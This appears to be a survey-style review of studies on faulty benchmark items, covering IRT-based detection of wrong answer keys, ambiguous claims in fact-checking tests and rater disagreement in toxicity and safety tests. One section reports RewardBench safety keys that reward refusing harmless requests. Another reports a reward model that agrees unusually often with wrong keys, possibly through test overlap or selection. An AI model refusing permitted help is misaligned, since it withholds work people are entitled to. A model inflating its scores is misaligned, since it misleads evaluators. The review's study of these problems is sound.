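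The researchers first tried the three statistics on 997 GSM8K questions, of which Vendrow and colleagues had judged 88 faulty. All three did better than simpler measures of disagreement. Many of the 88 were near the top of the rankings, but faulty questions quickly became less common further down, and each statistic missed different faults.

Experts then reviewed the 50 items that tetrachoric correlation ranked as most suspicious in each of nine tests. The tests covered school mathematics, medicine, common sense, Thai exams, several other MMLU subjects and AI safety. On the test with the highest precision, 42 of the 50 items were faulty, hence the paper's headline figure of "up to 84%". On GSM8K, the experts also found 16 faulty questions that the earlier review had missed.

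Fifty items make up a small part of most of these tests. Even if all 50 GSM8K suspects had been among the 88 known faults, the review would have found only 57% of those faults. In AIR-Bench, a safety test with 5,693 prompts, 50 items are less than 1% of the total.

The detector also needs many different models. Its precision on GSM8K rose as the researchers added more models, including larger ones and ones from other companies. They recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organizations, but had only 41 for AIR-Bench and 40 for the Thai exam.

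Truong and colleagues report 98% precision for a first pass in which OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 GSM8K questions. Only about 30 of the questions were faulty, so a single false alarm would have brought precision below 97%. The figure is therefore probably the share of all 100 verdicts that were correct. Most of the faults were grading problems, which a language model can spot without solving anything hard.

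### Land and Bikel: does success rise or fall with ability?

Land and Bikel's *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* uses a larger panel of 114 models, released between 2023 and 2026, and 20,986 items from seven tests. Three are multiple-choice tests of mathematics and science. The other four evaluate judges and reward models, which are models that score responses and help to train other models. Each item in these four asks the model to pick the best of two or four responses, and the answer key records which one the test's builders preferred.

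Their version of the curve has two more parameters. A floor, c, allows for lucky guesses, and a ceiling, d, is the chance that even an extremely strong model matches the key:

P = c + (d − c)/(1 + exp(−a(t − b)))

They fit this curve to each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1, so that success rises with ability, and once with it fixed at 0, so that success falls. They flag the item if the falling curve fits better, and rank the flagged items by how much better it fits.

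Whether the detector flags an item can depend on a single strong model. In a hypothetical case, 40 models answer a four-option item. Five of the 20 weaker models match the key, and none of the 20 stronger ones do. The falling curve fits clearly better than the rising one, so the detector flags the item. If the strongest model also matches the key, the rising curve fits slightly better and the detector no longer flags the item. A valid item that only future models can solve may therefore look mislabeled now if a wrong option attracts the strong current models. Land and Bikel advise maintainers to repeat the analysis as stronger models arrive. They describe the result as a list of items for review and do not propose changing keys automatically.

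Precision was 95% among the 200 highest-ranked items, compared with an average of 51% for confident learning. The 95% excludes items with no single best answer. GPT-5.4 judged the rest after reading other models' arguments for and against each answer key. GPT-5.4 was also in the panel, but removing it hardly changed the ranking. That does not rule out mistakes that GPT-5.4 shares with the other strong models.

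Much of the method's success comes from a simple signal, since ranking items by how often the ten strongest models missed them gave 91.5% precision at the same depth. With only seven models, the method's precision among the top 100 fell from 98% to 71%, slightly below that of the simple ranking.

### What caused the errors

Land and Bikel reviewed 522 of the highest-ranked items by hand, and the most common cause of faults was a mechanical labeling rule. In RM-Bench, a test of reward models, a user asked for a program in the Shakespeare Programming Language, but the response marked as better contains code in another language, Brainfuck. In JudgeBench, a program was supposed to extract the final answer by finding a number in bold. One response ended with "bold 4", so the program extracted the word "bold" and counted the response as wrong.

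Other errors came from older tests. In one calculus problem, a hawk's falling prey travels 209.1 meters, but the answer key became 198.7 when the problem was converted to multiple choice for MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench copied that key, so judges were expected to prefer a response of 198.7 over one of 202.7, although both are wrong.

A third group of suspect questions had no single best answer. All 16 suspect questions reviewed from a multiple-choice version of the MATH test listed the same answer twice in different formatting, so a benchmark builder could keep them all by accepting either option.

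RM-Bench supplied 374 of the 522 items. It includes several versions of each original pair, so one mistake can cause several flags, and the top 200 flags represent fewer than 200 separate errors.

RM-Bench also shows that whether an item is faulty can depend on what the test is for. Its hard version pairs a short, correct response with a longer, better formatted one that contains an error, to test whether judges prefer style to substance. The detector flagged 32% of the hard chat items, compared with 15% of the easy ones. Often the flag was justified because the "correct" response was too short to be useful, such as a single sentence in reply to a request for a program. But in one flagged pair, about why time seems to slow down in danger, the response marked correct lists six factors in one sentence. The other response explains each factor but has a heading with "Reduced awareness" instead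 of "Heightened awareness". Every generative model preferred the longer response, and Land and Bikel say the answer key is wrong. A builder testing whether judges notice errors in polished text could reasonably keep the item.

That pair was one of 27 items that every generative model failed. Such items add no information to the statistical fit, so Land and Bikel excluded them and inspected them separately. They judged 22 to be mislabeled, 5 to be a matter of taste and none to be valid. On ImageNet, only 61% of the images that every classifier missed had wrong labels. The results differ partly because most of the 27 items offered two responses, so models that found an item hard would still have guessed right about half the time.

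### Further down the list

The detector flagged 874 items in all. The published precision figures, which here count items with no single best answer as faulty, allow a rough breakdown of the whole collection.

| Part of the ranking | Items | Share faulty | Faulty items | Valid items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper half of the flagged items | 437 | 93% | 405 | 32 |
| Lower half of the flagged items | 437 | 69% | 303 | 134 |
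| Not flagged | 18,290 | 3% | about 550 | about 17,740 |

By this count, recall is about 56%. Deleting every flagged item would remove about 708 faulty items and 166 valid ones, less than 1% of all valid items. Losing those valid items could raise any model's overall score by at most about one point. This is one of the best results for automated cleaning among the cases so far.

The valid items the detector would remove are probably not typical. The collection includes 165 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond, whose builders kept a question only if two independent experts had answered it correctly. The detector flagged six of them, or 3.6%, compared with about 0.9% of the valid items in the other tests. On these six, weaker models answered almost at random while stronger ones agreed on a plausible wrong option. Land and Bikel could not check the GPQA answer keys without specialists,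 so they assumed all of them were right, and some of the six may be faulty. If all six are valid, the detector is about four times as likely to flag a valid expert question as a valid item from the other tests.

The method's recall on the hardest items is unknown. When a question is so hard that even the strongest models guess, they match a wrong answer key about as often as weak models do, so the statistics look normal. GPT-5.4 can't be relied on to catch such errors either.

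### Safety keys that reward refusal

The seven tests include five safety subsets, and the detector flagged 4% to 7% of the items in each. In the original RewardBench, every wrong safety key found in the manual review marked a refusal of a harmless request as the better response. In one item, a user asks for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbor about a shared fence, and the key marks a refusal as better than a response that supplies a template and recommends a lawyer. A reward model that agrees with such keys gets a higher safety score for being overcautious. Swapping the preferred response would turn these items into useful tests of over-refusal, whereas deleting them would only remove the undeserved credit.

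Other flagged safety items are borderline choices between helping and refusing, on which people also disagree. *MTEB-BR* (2026), a collection of Brazilian Portuguese tests, found something similar when it ranked the items in a hate-speech test by how badly they fit the curve. The worst-fitting items were mostly subjective cases near the boundary, and the study calls its list "a label-review screen, not a verdict".

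Strong models fail one safety item in AIR-Bench because they interpret it correctly. The prompt, written in heavy slang, asks for a graphic-novel character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" and technology entrepreneur. It is meant to test whether a model will write a negative stereotype of a woman. Models that took "bird" literally wrote harmless stories about birds and scored better. Truong and colleagues class the prompt as ambiguous. Rewriting it in plain English would preserve the test of stereotyping.

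### A reward model that agreed with the mistakes

Wrong keys can also help identify suspicious scores. On the preference tests, Land and Bikel counted how often each reward model agreed with the keys their detector had flagged most strongly. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of them, compared with 38% for its peers. It ranks high on the public leaderboard of RewardBench 2, where about 4.5% of the items were flagged this strongly. If the same rates hold there, agreeing with the errors gives it an advantage of about 2 points over its peers.

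The model's makers trained it on 40 million preference pairs from public collections, some of which may overlap with the tests. They may also have chosen data or model versions that did well on these benchmarks. Land and Bikel could not tell these explanations apart because the training data is not public. As with the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified, deleting the bad items would have removed the evidence.

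### RankJudge: how often are informative items faulty?

*RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the conflict between informative items and clean ones. It tests language-model judges on pairs of conversations, one of which has a single deliberate flaw in one turn. A judge gets credit only if it identifies the worse conversation, the turn and the type of flaw. Of 1,200 generated pairs, 821 passed automatic checks. The researchers then dropped 118 that all 21 judges got right or all got wrong, and called the remaining 703 informative.

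They then audited 120 of these pairs by hand and found that 17 (14%) had a wrong key or an ambiguous flaw. Most of the 17 were among the pairs that judges found hardest. The researchers removed those 17, then removed the hardest 5% of the remaining pairs (34) without checking each one. They acknowledge that the hardest pairs are also the most useful for telling the strongest judges apart.

The audit probably exaggerates the link between difficulty and faults. The researchers did the auditing themselves, could see every judge's verdict, and were instructed to treat a pair as suspicious when the strongest judges missed it. The main text describes the 120 pairs as a random sample, but according to an appendix, annotators worked through a "candidate noisy slice". If they picked suspicious pairs, the error rate among all 703 pairs is lower than 14%.

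In a second test, a small model trained on the hardest fifth of the pairs reached less than half the accuracy of one trained on the easiest three-fifths. Wrong answer keys would produce this result, but so would valid pairs that are too hard for a small model to learn from.

The 5% cut fell mainly on one skill. In 23 of the 34 deleted pairs, the flaw was that the assistant had guessed what an ambiguous question meant instead of asking. The cut removed 18% of the remaining pairs of this type and 2% of all the others. There was some reason to suspect this type, since it accounted for 11 of the 17 faulty pairs in the audit. If the audit sample was random, it contained about 23 pairs of this type, so nearly half of them were faulty. At that rate, about 30 faulty pairs of this type would remain even if every deleted pair was faulty. Reviewing all 137 pairs of this type by hand would have been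 a better remedy than deleting the hardest.

Removing the 34 pairs barely changed the ranking of the judges, so it did little to harm or improve the overall comparison. The rankings with and without those pairs had a rank correlation of at least 0.997, where 1 means an identical order, and the same ten judges stayed at the top.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about informative items, but the two studies define "informative" differently. Tang and colleagues count any pair on which the judges differ. Their statistical model gives each pair only a difficulty, so a pair with a wrong key looks very hard. The adaptive method in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* chooses each question for the information it would give about the model being tested, moving to harder questions after a right answer and easier ones after a wrong answer. It also estimates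 discrimination, which is usually low for items with a wrong key, and items with low discrimination give little information. Sets of 100 questions chosen this way contained an average of 0.01 mislabeled items, compared with 0.75 in random sets. The method can therefore avoid many faulty items without deleting any, so valid questions that are too hard for today's models remain available for later ones.

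## Fact-checking tests with the ambiguous claims taken out

A language model hallucinates when it states something false or unsupported by its sources. To measure how often this happens, developers split a model's output into claims and have another model, called a fact verifier, decide whether a document supports each one. Researchers test the verifiers on claims that people have labeled as supported or unsupported.

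These labels depend on how much a reader is willing to infer. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a betting company that deleted an offensive tweet. In the news report, a spokesperson says, "It was a joke, and no offense was meant." Part of the claim to be checked is that the company apologized. Some readers would accept the spokesperson's words as an apology and others would not, and nothing else in the report settles the question.

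### Sorting 344 disputed claims

Seo and colleagues collected 1,749 claims from 14 fact-checking tests, with about equal numbers labeled supported and unsupported. They looked for doubtful labels in three steps:

1. Four models (o3-mini, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B) judged each claim and explained their reasoning. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the human label.
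2. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, checked whether the explanations were complete, logically consistent and sound. Only claims with an explanation that passed all three checks went on to the next step, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers read each explanation and recorded whether its reasoning was correct and whether anything about it was debatable.

If both found the reasoning correct and saw nothing debatable, the original label was wrong (117 claims). If both found it incorrect and saw nothing debatable, the model was wrong (68). They classed the other 159 as ambiguous, after a second round of review to catch their own mistakes. The researchers then corrected the 117 labels and moved the 159 ambiguous claims into a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 claims became the cleaned set, ClearFacts.

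Only 34% of the flagged claims had a plainly wrong label. The figure rises to 80% if the ambiguous claims also count as faulty. Deleting every flagged claim would also have removed the 68 valid ones that a model had misjudged. In one, the article describes a photographer creeping up on a lion, which it calls "the hunter". The claim says that the camera's shutter alerted the lion to the hunter's presence. The model took "the hunter" to mean the photographer and wrongly accepted the claim.

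Before assembling the 1,749 claims, the researchers had made a much larger deletion. They had a model read each statement without its document and discard it if it seemed vague or unverifiable. This removed about 42% of the statements, including "Employees have 52 days to accept." A reader with the document could probably tell which employees and which offer the statement refers to. In a sample of 100 statements from each source test, the filter rejected 85 from one and 6 from another. Nobody has measured how many of the rejected statements were valid.

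### How much of the rise came from removal?

The table shows scores and ranks for nine verifiers. It leaves out the four models that helped find the doubtful labels. The score is macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. MiniCheck is a small model trained for fact-checking, and the others are general models from 2024 and early 2025.

The "labels corrected" column estimates what the score would have been if the researchers had corrected the 117 labels but kept the ambiguous claims with their original labels. It weights the ClearFacts score by 1,590/1,749 and the GrayFacts score by 159/1,749. The estimate is approximate because F1 scores, unlike accuracies, do not average exactly.

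| Verifier | Original data | Labels corrected | ClearFacts | GrayFacts | Rise from correction | Rise from removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 80.6 | 86.0 (1st) | 26.7 (2nd) | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| MiniCheck 7B | 73.4 (2nd) | 76.6 | 81.2 (5th) | 30.9 (1st) | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 78.5 | 85.4 (2nd) | 9.4 (6th) | 5.8 | 6.9 |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 76.2 | 82.9 (3rd) | 8.7 (7th) | 5.4 | 6.7 |
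| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 75.3 | 81.7 (4th) | 11.1 (4th) | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 74.5 | 81.2 (6th) | 7.5 (9th) | 5.6 | 6.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67.7 (7th) | 73.2 | 79.5 (7th) | 10.6 (5th) | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 (8th) | 71.7 | 78.1 (8th) | 8.2 (8th) | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.0 (9th) | 62.3 | 67.2 (9th) | 13.5 (3rd) | 3.3 | 4.9 |

Scores rose by an average of 10.9 points, about 4.9 from correction and 6.0 from removal. MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth, also mostly because of removal. Correction alone would have left it third, narrowly ahead of R1-Qwen.

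The GrayFacts scores are far below chance. Seo and colleagues suggest this is because the source tests treat unclear cases differently, but their selection method must also contribute. A claim could enter GrayFacts only if a strong model had contradicted its label, and similar models will tend to contradict that label too. The published figures imply that o1 disagreed with about nine in ten of the original GrayFacts labels.

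ClearFacts still contains the ambiguous claims on which all four models happened to match the original label, and verifiers get credit for matching those labels. Suppose a test has 200 ambiguous claims and a model matches the label on half of them. Removing only the 100 mismatches raises its score, although the 100 remaining matches are just as arbitrary.

GrayFacts scores also depend on how strict a verifier is. At least three-quarters of these claims seem to have been originally labeled "unsupported". MiniCheck and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored highest, each accepted 56% of them, while the six other models with published figures accepted 82% to 89%. The general models were told to accept a claim if the document strongly implied it. o1 accepted 86% under that prompt, but 60% under another that gave nine worked examples and told it to reject a claim if the document lacked any of its information.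 Many of these disputes are therefore about the standard of proof, and a benchmark builder could settle them by stating one.

Some of the removed claims hardly seem ambiguous. One says the average American man weighs around 198 pounds, and the document gives 197.9. The test's builders could have corrected that label and kept the claim.

When a claim really has two defensible verdicts, the original label is no better than the model's answer, so the rise in score from removing such claims is not simply inflation. But the score depends on how the ambiguous claims are handled. By the same approximation, o1 scores 78.5 if they keep their original labels, 85.4 if they are removed, and 86.7 if the grader accepts either verdict.

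### Why an all-claims rule removes long answers

*MUCH* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter disagreement filter. It tests methods that use a model's own word probabilities to estimate which parts of its answer are false. Four small models answered factual questions in four languages, and a program split the 6,448 answers into 34,145 short claims. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 then labeled each claim correct or incorrect, using passages from Wikipedia. The researchers kept an answer only if the two models agreed on every claim in it.

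They had first allowed a neutral label for ambiguous or irrelevant claims, but replaced it with the filter because the label caused most of the disagreements between annotators.

The filtering kept 4,873 answers, or 76%, but only 61% of the claims. The paper reports that the removed answers averaged 5.30 claims, compared with 4.26 for those kept, but 5.30 is the average for all the answers before filtering. The totals show that the 1,575 removed answers contained 13,394 claims, an average of 8.5, which is about twice the average for the kept answers.

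An all-claims rule removes long answers more often even if their claims are no more doubtful. If the two models disagree on a share d of claims, independently of one another, an answer with n claims survives with probability

(1 − d)ⁿ

With d = 5%, a one-claim answer survives 95% of the time, a four-claim answer 81%, an eight-claim answer 66% and a sixteen-claim answer 44%. At the original average of 5.3 claims, 76% survive, which matches the share that Dentan and colleagues kept.

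Disagreements come in clusters. Under the labeling rules, if an answer names the wrong person, any details it adds about that person are also incorrect, so two models that disagree about the name will also disagree about the details. This clustering reduces the number of answers that contain a dispute, but removing an answer still removes its undisputed claims. The agreement score between the two models, 0.753, implies that they disagreed on at most about 12% of all claims, or about 4,200. Both models therefore gave the same label to at least about 9,200 of the 13,394 deleted claims.

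The filter also changed the mix of answers, keeping 84% of those from Gemma 3 4B and 69% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Among the surviving answers, 77% of Gemma's and 49% of Llama's contain a false claim, so the finished test overrepresents the model that makes more errors. The filter may have kept more of Gemma's answers because they were shorter or because their errors were easier to recognize.

The filter did remove claims that people dispute. Agreement between two human annotators was 0.797 on a random sample before filtering and 0.922 on another sample afterward. But on the filtered sample, the annotators' agreement with the labels from GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are the answer key for most of the test, was only 0.821 and 0.848. The annotators therefore differed from the models about twice as often as from each other, presumably because the two models share some mistakes.

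MUCH scores each claim separately, so it could have left only the disputed claims unscored and kept the rest of each answer. That would have preserved most of the deleted material and more of the long answers, which give a user the most claims to check.

### Experts review the judges' objections

In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) corrected labels instead of deleting items. They took 160 items from each of four data sets in TRUE, a collection of tests for whether a text is consistent with its source. GPT-4 and PaLM 2 each judged every item under four prompts. The researchers averaged the eight probabilities for each item and compared the resulting verdict with the original label.

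For example, one source says that Hillary Clinton was the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The text to check, "She is the nominee in 2016," was labeled "inconsistent". The models gave a 98% probability that it was consistent, and the experts also judged it consistent.

Two of the researchers reviewed every disputed item without seeing the original label or the models' verdict. The counts in the table follow from the published percentages.

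| Data set | Kind of text | Disputed items | Wrong labels | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 63 | 27 | 43% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 55 | 34 | 62% |
| VitaminC | factual claims | 28 | 13 | 46% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 36 | 10 | 28% |
| All | | 182 | 84 | 46% |

Deleting every disputed item would have removed 98 items with correct labels along with the 84 errors. Precision was lowest on PAWS, whose builders swapped words to create sentences that look alike but can differ in meaning. When the models' confidence was above 95%, more than two-thirds of the disputed labels were wrong, so a builder with little time should review those first.

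Most of the reviewers' disagreements were not signs of ambiguity. The reviewers agreed on 76% of the items they reviewed at first and on 93% after discussion. Most of the changes were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one reviewer noticed a contradiction that the other missed. A filter that deleted items after the first round would have removed many that were hard to read closely but not ambiguous.

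Correcting the labels raised GPT-4's accuracy from 73% to 83%, and the seven general language models gained between 3 and 10 points. The paper's headline figure of up to 15% is a relative increase in the area under the ROC curve, which measures how well a model ranks consistent texts above inconsistent ones. Of the two smaller models trained on the original labels, one stayed at 87% and the other, DeBERTa-v3, fell from 76% to 73% and from second place to eighth of nine. DeBERTa-v3 had probably learned the labeling errors, as LayoutLMv3 did with scanned documents.

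Part of the rise in accuracy came from how items were chosen for review. The experts reviewed only items on which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 together had contradicted the label, so corrections could only raise the pair's joint accuracy, which went from 72% to 85%. GPT-4o was not one of the judges and still gained 9 points. This suggests that much of the improvement was real, though GPT-4o comes from the same company as GPT-4.

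### Keeping the ambiguous claims

Test builders who delete ambiguous claims argue that such claims cannot show whether a verifier is right. *FECT* (2025), a test about call-center conversations, gives this reason and reports an agreement score of 0.82 among its annotators after the deletion. But deleting disputed items raises agreement whether the annotators disagreed because the claims were ambiguous or because the annotators were careless.

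Other papers give unclear claims a separate label. *DeepFact* (2026) uses "inconclusive" for sentences in research reports that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) keeps 175 claims (9.1% of its data) that cannot be true or false, such as opinions, and labels them "unevaluable". It excludes only 20 claims that nobody could interpret. Like the uncertain group in HLE-Verified, the labeled claims can still be scored separately.

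Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, also record why a claim is unclear. One summary says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus won the Masters Tournament six times, but the source mentions only that he collected his sixth green jacket. The claim follows only if the reader knows that the jacket is the winner's prize. The researchers label it "out-dependent", meaning that the source supports it only when combined with outside knowledge. About 9% of the sentences in their test have this label. A hospital that wants every statement traceable to a patient's file can count them as unsupported, while a news site can accept them. A separate label, "ambiguous", covers sentences that can be read in two ways, and the annotators record the verdict for each reading.

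Scoring the parts of a claim separately can narrow some disputes. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) divides a claim about France's population into the figure, the year and the territory covered. If the year is wrong, the claim loses only part of its credit.

Another option is to score a verifier against the spread of human answers. Let p be the share of readers who call a claim supported, and q the probability that the verifier gives to "supported". One suitable penalty is

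p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term depends only on the readers, so the verifier does best by setting q equal to p. If six of ten readers accept the claim about the apology, a verifier that gives a 60% probability that the claim is supported gets a penalty of 0.24, the lowest possible. A verifier that answers 100% gets 0.40, and one that answers 0% gets 0.60. A grader that used the majority verdict would rate the first two equally.

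This needs more readers than most fact-checking tests have. A six-to-four split among ten readers is consistent with anywhere from about 30% to 80% of all readers accepting the claim, and two annotators give almost no information about how much readers disagree. At the four minutes per claim that Seo and colleagues report, ten readings of each GrayFacts claim would take about 106 hours. Ding and colleagues present their labels as a cheaper alternative to collecting many votes.

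The readers also have to be careful. Nahum and colleagues had three crowd workers label each of 400 TRUE items, and the workers agreed barely more often than chance. Of the texts that all three called consistent, 38% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. A verifier scored against those votes would do better by matching the workers' careless mistakes. If readers first discuss their disagreements, as the two experts did, they correct many of the oversights, and the disagreement that remains is more likely to reflect real ambiguity.

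## Toxicity and safety tests whose raters disagree

Toxicity tests measure how well a classifier recognizes hateful, insulting or threatening language. Safety tests measure more broadly whether a chatbot produces harmful responses, or whether a moderation model catches them. In both, the answer key is often the majority vote of a few human raters. Rereading a document can help settle whether it supports a claim, but whether a joke demeans a group depends partly on the reader.

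*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) separates several causes of such disagreement. Some raters make operational mistakes, such as judging a user's dangerous request when they were asked to judge the chatbot's harmless reply. Sometimes the rules are ambiguous, as when a reply declines to answer but explains how to search for the answer. Other raters hold different values, for example about frank information on sex. A filter that removes items on which raters disagree deletes all of these cases.

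### Members and non-members of the targeted group

In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) measured how often members of a targeted group and non-members judge harm differently. They took 2,520 machine-written statements about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, LGBTQ+, Mexican and Muslim people, and women. GPT-4o then wrote hostile and harmless online discussions around the statements, which added 4,302 items after people had removed the unconvincing ones. Each item got three ratings from members of the targeted group and three from non-members, on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely toxic). A score above 3 counted as toxic.

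Members and non-members disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Suvarna and colleagues use "missed harm" for items that only members see as toxic, and "amplified harm" for items that only non-members do. Amplified harm was more common overall, especially for posts about women and about LGBTQ+, Jewish and Black people. Missed harm was more common for posts about Asian people, and the two were roughly equally common for posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people. Total disagreement was highest for posts about Black and LGBTQ+ people.

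Some of the 27.5% must be due to chance, because three raters are too few to represent a whole group. If a quarter of all people, inside and outside the group, would call a post toxic, the majorities of two random panels of three would still differ 26% of the time. But chance would not explain why non-members saw harm more often than members in posts about some groups and less often in posts about others. The ratings also differed significantly between members and non-members, though only weakly for posts about Latino and Mexican people.

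A builder who kept only the items on which members and non-members agree would drop about 1,880 of the 6,822, including every item where members report a harm that non-members miss.

The researchers scored classifiers only against the members' ratings, so it is unknown whether the classifiers agree more with non-members' ratings. The last two columns of the table are estimates from the published accuracies and F1 scores. They assume 40% of the test items are toxic, as in the whole collection.

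| Classifier | Accuracy | Toxic items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API (Google) | 58.6% | 13% | 11% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 63.6% | 22% | 8% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 68.7% | 50% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 67.9% | 89% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 69.7% | 94% | 46% |
| LlamaCitizen, trained on members' ratings | 75.2% | 79% | 27% |

The accuracy figures don't show that the tools err in opposite directions. Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation tool miss most of what members consider toxic, while the general models flag nearly half of what members consider harmless. A classifier that labeled everything harmless would be 60% accurate, slightly better than Perspective API, which the researchers ran with a fairly high threshold.

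Who rates the training data also matters, but less than these gaps suggest. The same Llama model scored 72.3% after training on non-members' ratings, 75.2% with members' ratings and 74.9% with a majority vote of both. The last two scores differ by only two of the 669 test items. The majority vote did so well partly because members cast half the votes, which is rare in ordinary rating pools.

### How majority votes hide small groups

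Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) argue in *When the Majority is Wrong* that members of a targeted group are usually well placed to judge whether a statement harms them. The statement affects them most, and they probably have the most relevant experience.

Black raters have little influence in a typical rating pool. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (Arhin, Baldini and colleagues, 2021) examined the Social Bias Inference Corpus, which contains about 45,000 posts. Of its ratings, 80% came from people who identified as white and 4% from people who identified as Black. If a post gets three random ratings from that pool, there is an 89% chance that none comes from a Black rater. The chance that at least two do, which is enough to decide the vote, is less than 1%.

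Arhin and colleagues report that Black raters opposed the final label more often than white raters, 17.4% against 12.2%, but they describe these figures in two ways. The main text presents them as the share of raters who opposed a final label at least once. An appendix lists them as "opposition rates" beside the number of samples each group rated. The appendix's description is more plausible, because the 307 raters averaged about 480 ratings each, and almost everyone would oppose at least one final label in that many. So the figures are probably the share of each group's labels that differed from the final one.

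This is weak evidence about Black readers in general. If each Black rater gave the average number of ratings, their 5,522 ratings would come from only about a dozen people. Some of the gap also arises because white raters cast most of the votes that set the final labels. Small groups did not always oppose more often, as the rate for raters listed as Native was only 7.5%.

*Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022) more directly compares separate pools of African American, LGBTQ and control raters. The African American and LGBTQ pools each disagreed strongly with the control raters about toxicity on more than 12% of comments, but about threats and profanity on fewer than 1%. If carelessness were the main cause, the rates of disagreement should have been more similar across these labels.

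*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) reports far more ratings per item than most tests have. In one part of the data set, 123 American raters of different ages and ethnic groups each judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. A rating counted as "unsafe" if the rater answered yes to any of 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. After the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, about 60% of the remaining ratings were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

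A safety expert also labeled every conversation, and five other experts checked each label. The expert label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true. Dropping all of these as disputed would remove about 105 conversations that experts consider unsafe and only 14 that they consider safe. The experts write the rating rules and may apply them more strictly than ordinary users would, so their label may not be right. But most of the deleted conversations would contain possible harms that many people overlook.

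### The disagreement deconvolution

Majority voting can inflate scores even if the builder keeps every item, because it discards the minority's ratings. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) estimated the size of this inflation in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*. They wanted to credit a classifier in proportion to the share of people who would agree with its verdict, while ignoring raters' accidental errors. Their method requires the classifier to give a single verdict, as a moderator must, whereas scoring against a distribution of answers does not.

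For a yes-or-no label, the method works as follows:

1. Find how often raters contradict themselves when they see the same item twice. Call this share r, and calculate it separately for items with different levels of agreement.
2. Work out p, the chance that a single rating differs from the answer that rater would usually give. Two ratings conflict when exactly one of them is unusual, so r = 2p(1 − p), which gives p = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2.
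3. Subtract p from the share of raters who gave each answer, set any negative result to zero, and rescale the shares to add up to 100%.
4. Draw new labels for each item from the adjusted shares, and score the classifier against them.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to a collection of 1.8 million online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit. If six of ten raters call a comment toxic, the raw shares are 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". Raters contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time on comments with about this level of agreement, so p is 17.6%. Subtracting p from each share leaves 42.4% and 22.4%, which rescale to 65% and 35%. A classifier that answers "toxic" therefore gets 65% credit, instead of the full credit it would get under majority voting.

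The method can also erase a real minority opinion. If one rater in ten dissents and p is 10% or more, step 3 treats the dissent as a mistake.

A popular model from a competition on this collection had an area under the ROC curve of 0.973, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the adjustment, this fell to 0.726, and the share of toxic labels the model caught fell from 82.7% to 49.9%.

Model errors explain little of this drop. The table shows how an ideal classifier would score on several tasks if it always predicted the majority's label, and so scored perfectly against the majority's labels.

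| Task | Measure | Against every rating | Against stable opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | area under curve | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| Credibility of news articles | accuracy | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Adult content on web pages | accuracy | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Photographs in ten classes | accuracy | 90.1% | 91.1% |
| Meaning of an ambiguous word | accuracy | 98.7% | 99.7% |

On the toxic comments, the ideal classifier catches only 49.4% of the stable "toxic" opinions. The rest are minority opinions about comments that most raters accept, so a test with majority labels counts none of them.

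The exact size of the fall is uncertain. Removing slips raises the toxicity score from 0.697 by only about an eighth of its distance to 1. Estimating p differently, from patterns across raters, raises it to 0.806, more than a third of the distance. Gordon and colleagues also checked their method on 577 comments that some raters had judged at least three times, and it closed only 27% to 36% of the gap between scores on raw ratings and scores on raters' usual answers. The method therefore probably leaves some slips in place, and 0.73 may be too low.

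### What safety benchmarks drop

Some recent safety tests drop few disputed items. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of how AI agents handle risk, lists eight dropped samples. Four had no clear user request, three showed an action that fit several labels, and one contained a thought that fit several labels. The builders also removed other scenarios that lacked a clear request. They kept 243 items, including 67 with only a majority label and 11 ties, and had reviewers settle the unresolved cases.

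*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which tests models on country-specific harms and sensitivities, has a stricter rule. Two native speakers run several checks on each item, including whether it is natural, harmful and in the right category. One rejection on any check removes the item, so it is dropped if only one speaker considers it harmful. SWE-bench Verified similarly removed a task after one objection. On the check with the least agreement, the two speakers disagreed on an average of 7.3% of items, so that check alone must have removed at least about that share.

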